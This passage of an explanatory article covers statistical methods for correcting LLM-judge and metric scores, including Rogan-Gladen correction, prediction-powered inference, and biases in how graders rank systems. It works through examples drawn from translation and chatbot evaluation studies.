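Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. People label a calibration set of answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge's verdicts on those answers provide estimates of q₀ and q₁. The confidence interval includes chance error from both the limited number of test answers and the limited number of human labels. Many reports of judge scores include only the error from the test answers, which can make the interval far too narrow.

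The correction magnifies errors because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. For the grader that is right 70% of the time, dividing by 0.4 multiplies every error in p by 2.5. In the example of harmful answers, if the false-alarm rate were 5.5% instead of the assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless answers. With fewer, the corrected estimate can be negative.

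Lee and colleagues show that, of the five estimators they compare, only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets have different shares of good answers. It still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. If those rates depend on something like response length, the researchers suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then averaging. The estimator also extends to more than two categories by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true category.

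If the grader's error rates change, correcting with the old rates can make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose half of a new chatbot's answers are good, as before, but its bad answers are more persuasive, and the grader's specificity falls from 70% to 60%. The grader now labels 55% of the answers good. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives 62.5%, which increases the false gain from 5 points to 12.5.

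### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human labels from the same set of answers that the developer wants to know about. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. The grader scores a large number of answers, and the developer averages the scores.
2. People label a small random sample of answers from the same source. The grader scores these too, and the developer calculates how far the average label is from the grader's average.
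3. The developer adds that difference to the grader's average from the large set.

Suppose the grader's scores average 3.9 on 2,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, its scores average 3.8 and the human labels average 3.4. The estimate of the average human label is 3.9 + (3.4 − 3.8) = 3.5.

We can also write this sum as 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8). The average human label, 3.4, is the starting estimate, and the difference between the grader's two averages adjusts it for the sample. The grader's lower average on the labelled answers suggests that they are slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate goes up by 0.1. If the grader scored every answer one point higher, both of its averages would rise by a point and the estimate would still be 3.5.

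Both sets are random samples from the same source, so the grader's two averages differ only by chance. The adjustment therefore averages zero over repeated samples, however biased the grader is. A grader with the right mean has no advantage over one that scores every item two points too high.

### Why the saving depends on correlation

A good grader reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision. The derivation below assumes there are enough unlabelled answers that chance error in their average is negligible. There are L labelled answers. The labels have an SD of σy, the grader's scores have an SD of σx, and the correlation between the two is r. The developer may multiply the grader's scores by a weight, λ.

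1. With human labels alone, the variance of the estimated average is σy²/L.
2. With the grader, the chance error comes from averaging y − λx over the labelled answers. Its variance is (σy² − 2λrσxσy + λ²σx²)/L.
3. This is smallest when λ = rσy/σx, the same multiplier as in the best linear rescaling.
4. Substituting that weight gives a variance of σy²(1 − r²)/L.

Without the grader, it would take L/(1 − r²) human labels to match the precision of L human labels plus the grader, where r is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human labels. The grader therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r², which is 9% when r is 0.3, 49% when r is 0.7 and 81% when r is 0.9. This reduction does not depend on the means, and the choice of weight removes any effect of the grader's SD.

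Shuffling a grader's scores would eliminate the saving. But Grader C, whose scores put the ten essays in reverse order, would be as useful as a perfect grader, because a negative weight corrects the order.

Matching the SDs can make the estimate less precise if the developer leaves the weight at 1. The variance is then 2σy²(1 − r)/L, which is higher than with human labels alone whenever r is below 0.5.

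The table compares approximate margins of error at 95% confidence. The calculations are for 2,000 unlabelled answers and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones, when 80% of answers are good.

| Grader's accuracy on good and bad answers | Human labels alone | Correction for error rates | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±5.5 points | ±16.7 points | ±5.3 points |
| 90% | ±5.5 points | ±5.7 points | ±4.0 points |
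| 95% | ±5.5 points | ±3.9 points | ±3.2 points |

Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated, but it fails when the labels come from an older set with a different mix of good and bad answers. For example, the 70% grader's average needed no adjustment for the chatbot whose answers were half good. With labels from that chatbot, prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 would also leave the new chatbot's average unadjusted, giving 62% as its share of good answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would still give 80% on average.

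At 70% accuracy, the grader is hardly worth using with either method. Lee and colleagues also compared their corrected estimates with estimates made from the same number of human labels alone. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than the human-only one, although stronger judges came closer.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A developer testing a new frontier model may well have no judge more accurate than that model.

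### How much labelling current metrics save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to machine translation. It used six datasets from an annual translation competition, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and over 1,000 texts. Every translation had scores from people and from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

To compare two systems, the researchers took the difference between the systems' scores on each text. The share of human labels that a metric saves is the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in the metric's scores. They averaged this share over all pairs of systems to get an overall figure for each metric.

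Depending on the dataset, the best metric saved between 9.3% and 18.6% of the labels. BLEU, an old metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, saved between 0.3% and 4.3%. Even a saving of 18.6% narrows a confidence interval by only about 10%. The savings were probably small partly because two good systems often translate a text about equally well, so much of the difference between their human scores is rating noise, which no metric can predict.

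A metric's success at ranking whole systems was a poor guide to how many labels it saved:

| Dataset and metric | Correlation between system averages | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English, CometKiwi-XXL | .987 | 10.1% |
| Japanese to English, XLsim | .987 | 5.6% |
| Japanese to English, embed_llama | .971 | 1.6% |
| Chinese to English, COMET-22 | .942 | 9.3% |
| Chinese to English, MetricX-XXL (2019 version) | .984 | 6.4% |

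CometKiwi-XXL and XLsim had the same correlation with the human averages, but CometKiwi-XXL saved nearly twice as many labels. On the Chinese texts, COMET-22 had the lower system-level correlation of the two metrics but saved more labels.

Gao and colleagues also tested estimates made without human labels. They repeatedly drew samples of translations and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the gap between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true gap about 30% of the time. They were narrow because they used many translations, but they were often centred on the wrong value. Adding more machine-scored translations would make them narrower without moving the centre. When Gao and colleagues added some human labels and used prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time and were still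 narrower than those based on human labels alone.

With very few labels, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer choice. They estimated the weight λ from the same labels they used for the interval, which can make the interval slightly too narrow.

### Agreement on averages and on single items

A grader usually agrees with people better on averages than on single items, because averaging reduces random errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and LLM judges rated 300 responses. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation between people and judges from .60 to .78 for guardedness (how cautious a response was) and from .14 to .38 for deference. For the other three traits, the correlations between model averages ranged from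 .53 to .62.

These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy slightly, because the researchers chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores. The correlations between averages are also uncertain, since they come from only 25 models. Still, a judge with a correlation of .14 on single responses would be nearly useless for picking the more deferential of two answers, while a correlation of .38 on model averages gives at least some information.

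Translation researchers call the two kinds of agreement segment-level and system-level, where a segment is one text and a system is the program that translated it. Gehrmann notes that a grader with one kind of agreement does not always have the other, and recommends choosing the kind that matches how people will use the grader. A leaderboard needs system-level agreement, and a reward model needs segment-level agreement.

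Gehrmann therefore advises reward-model researchers to report segment-level results and calibration. Gehrmann also argues that a benchmark like RewardBench 2 is closer to a system-level test, which is debatable because the benchmark compares single responses to the same prompt.

Segment-level agreement does not guarantee system-level agreement either. Suppose the true average scores of many systems have an SD of 0.3, and the quality of each system's answers varies around its average with an SD of 1. A grader adds a random error with an SD of 2 to every answer's score. In a second version, the grader also has a fixed bias for or against each system, and these biases have an SD of 0.3 across systems.

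| Grader's errors | Correlation on single answers | Correlation on system averages, 400 answers each | The same with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Random, plus a bias for each system | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The random errors on single answers are so large that the system biases barely affect the correlation. Averaging removes the random errors but leaves the biases, which are as large as the true differences between systems, so scoring more answers helps very little.

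### When a grader favours one system

The gap that a grader measures between two systems equals the true gap plus the difference between its average errors on them. A grader that scores both systems 0.3 points too high gets the gap right, even though both averages are wrong. If a grader instead scores system A 0.1 points too high and system B 0.1 points too low, its average over an equal number of answers from each will match the human average. But it will overstate A's advantage by 0.2 points, so it will rank A first even if B is better by 0.1 points.

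A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the systems differ widely in quality but are similar in style. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites earlier work on ranking texts in which disagreements occurred mostly on pairs of similar quality, which limited their effect on the overall order. It also warns that bias can disturb a ranking even if the judge is highly accurate. This risk matters more as leading systems become harder to tell apart.

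Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a ranking is right, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, judges disagreed with the human vote on many of the same comparisons, and the majority verdict of five judges was no better than the best single judge.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, human judgments placed a group of reference systems, called oracles, above every system that used a language model to rank its results. LLM judges placed the oracles below all of those systems. They also missed some real differences between strong systems. The judges were older models, so the size of the effect may have changed, but anyone comparing such different kinds of systems should check for it.

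When a grader is biased towards stronger systems, a leaderboard based on its grades can rank the systems correctly but exaggerate the gaps between them. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had language models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The judges tended to favour the model that did better on the task overall, which made them less reliable when the weaker model had the correct answer. The paper suggests that this happens because stronger models write more convincingly.

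A judge's preferences about formatting and length can also favour one system. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that judges' style preferences could disadvantage models trained on text with little formatting. It also found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction developed for one judge may not work for another.

In the study of 25 models, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with the models' average word counts, compared with .44 for human ratings. People apparently distinguished long answers from needlessly long ones better than the judges did. A developer who used these judges to compare the verbosity of two models would mostly be comparing the length of their answers.

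Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate such biases by treating a judge's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length, formatting and tone. A few human labels are enough to estimate the weights, test which features make the judge differ from people, and adjust the scores. The adjusted scores agreed better with human ratings in tests with six LLM judges and two datasets.

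Maia Polo and colleagues point out that people may value some of these features too. If both people and the judge prefer detailed answers, removing all effect of length from the judge's scores could make those scores agree less with human ratings. Their method avoids this by correcting only for differences between the judge's preferences and people's, but it can adjust only for features the researchers measured.

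Having people label a random sample of each system's answers also lets the developer correct for biases that nobody thought to measure, provided the correction is calculated separately for each system. A single shared correction would not remove differences in the grader's bias between systems. The systems should also answer the same prompts. Gao and colleagues estimate that using different texts for the two systems would increase the variance of a human-only comparison by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

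The number of labels needed depends on the size of the reported gap. Suppose the difference between a grader's errors on two systems varies from prompt to prompt with an SD of 1 point. Labelling both systems' answers to 100 prompts would measure the average difference to within about 0.2 points, which is precise enough to check a reported gap of 0.5 points. For a gap of 0.1 points, it would take about 400 prompts just to reduce the margin of error to the size of the gap.
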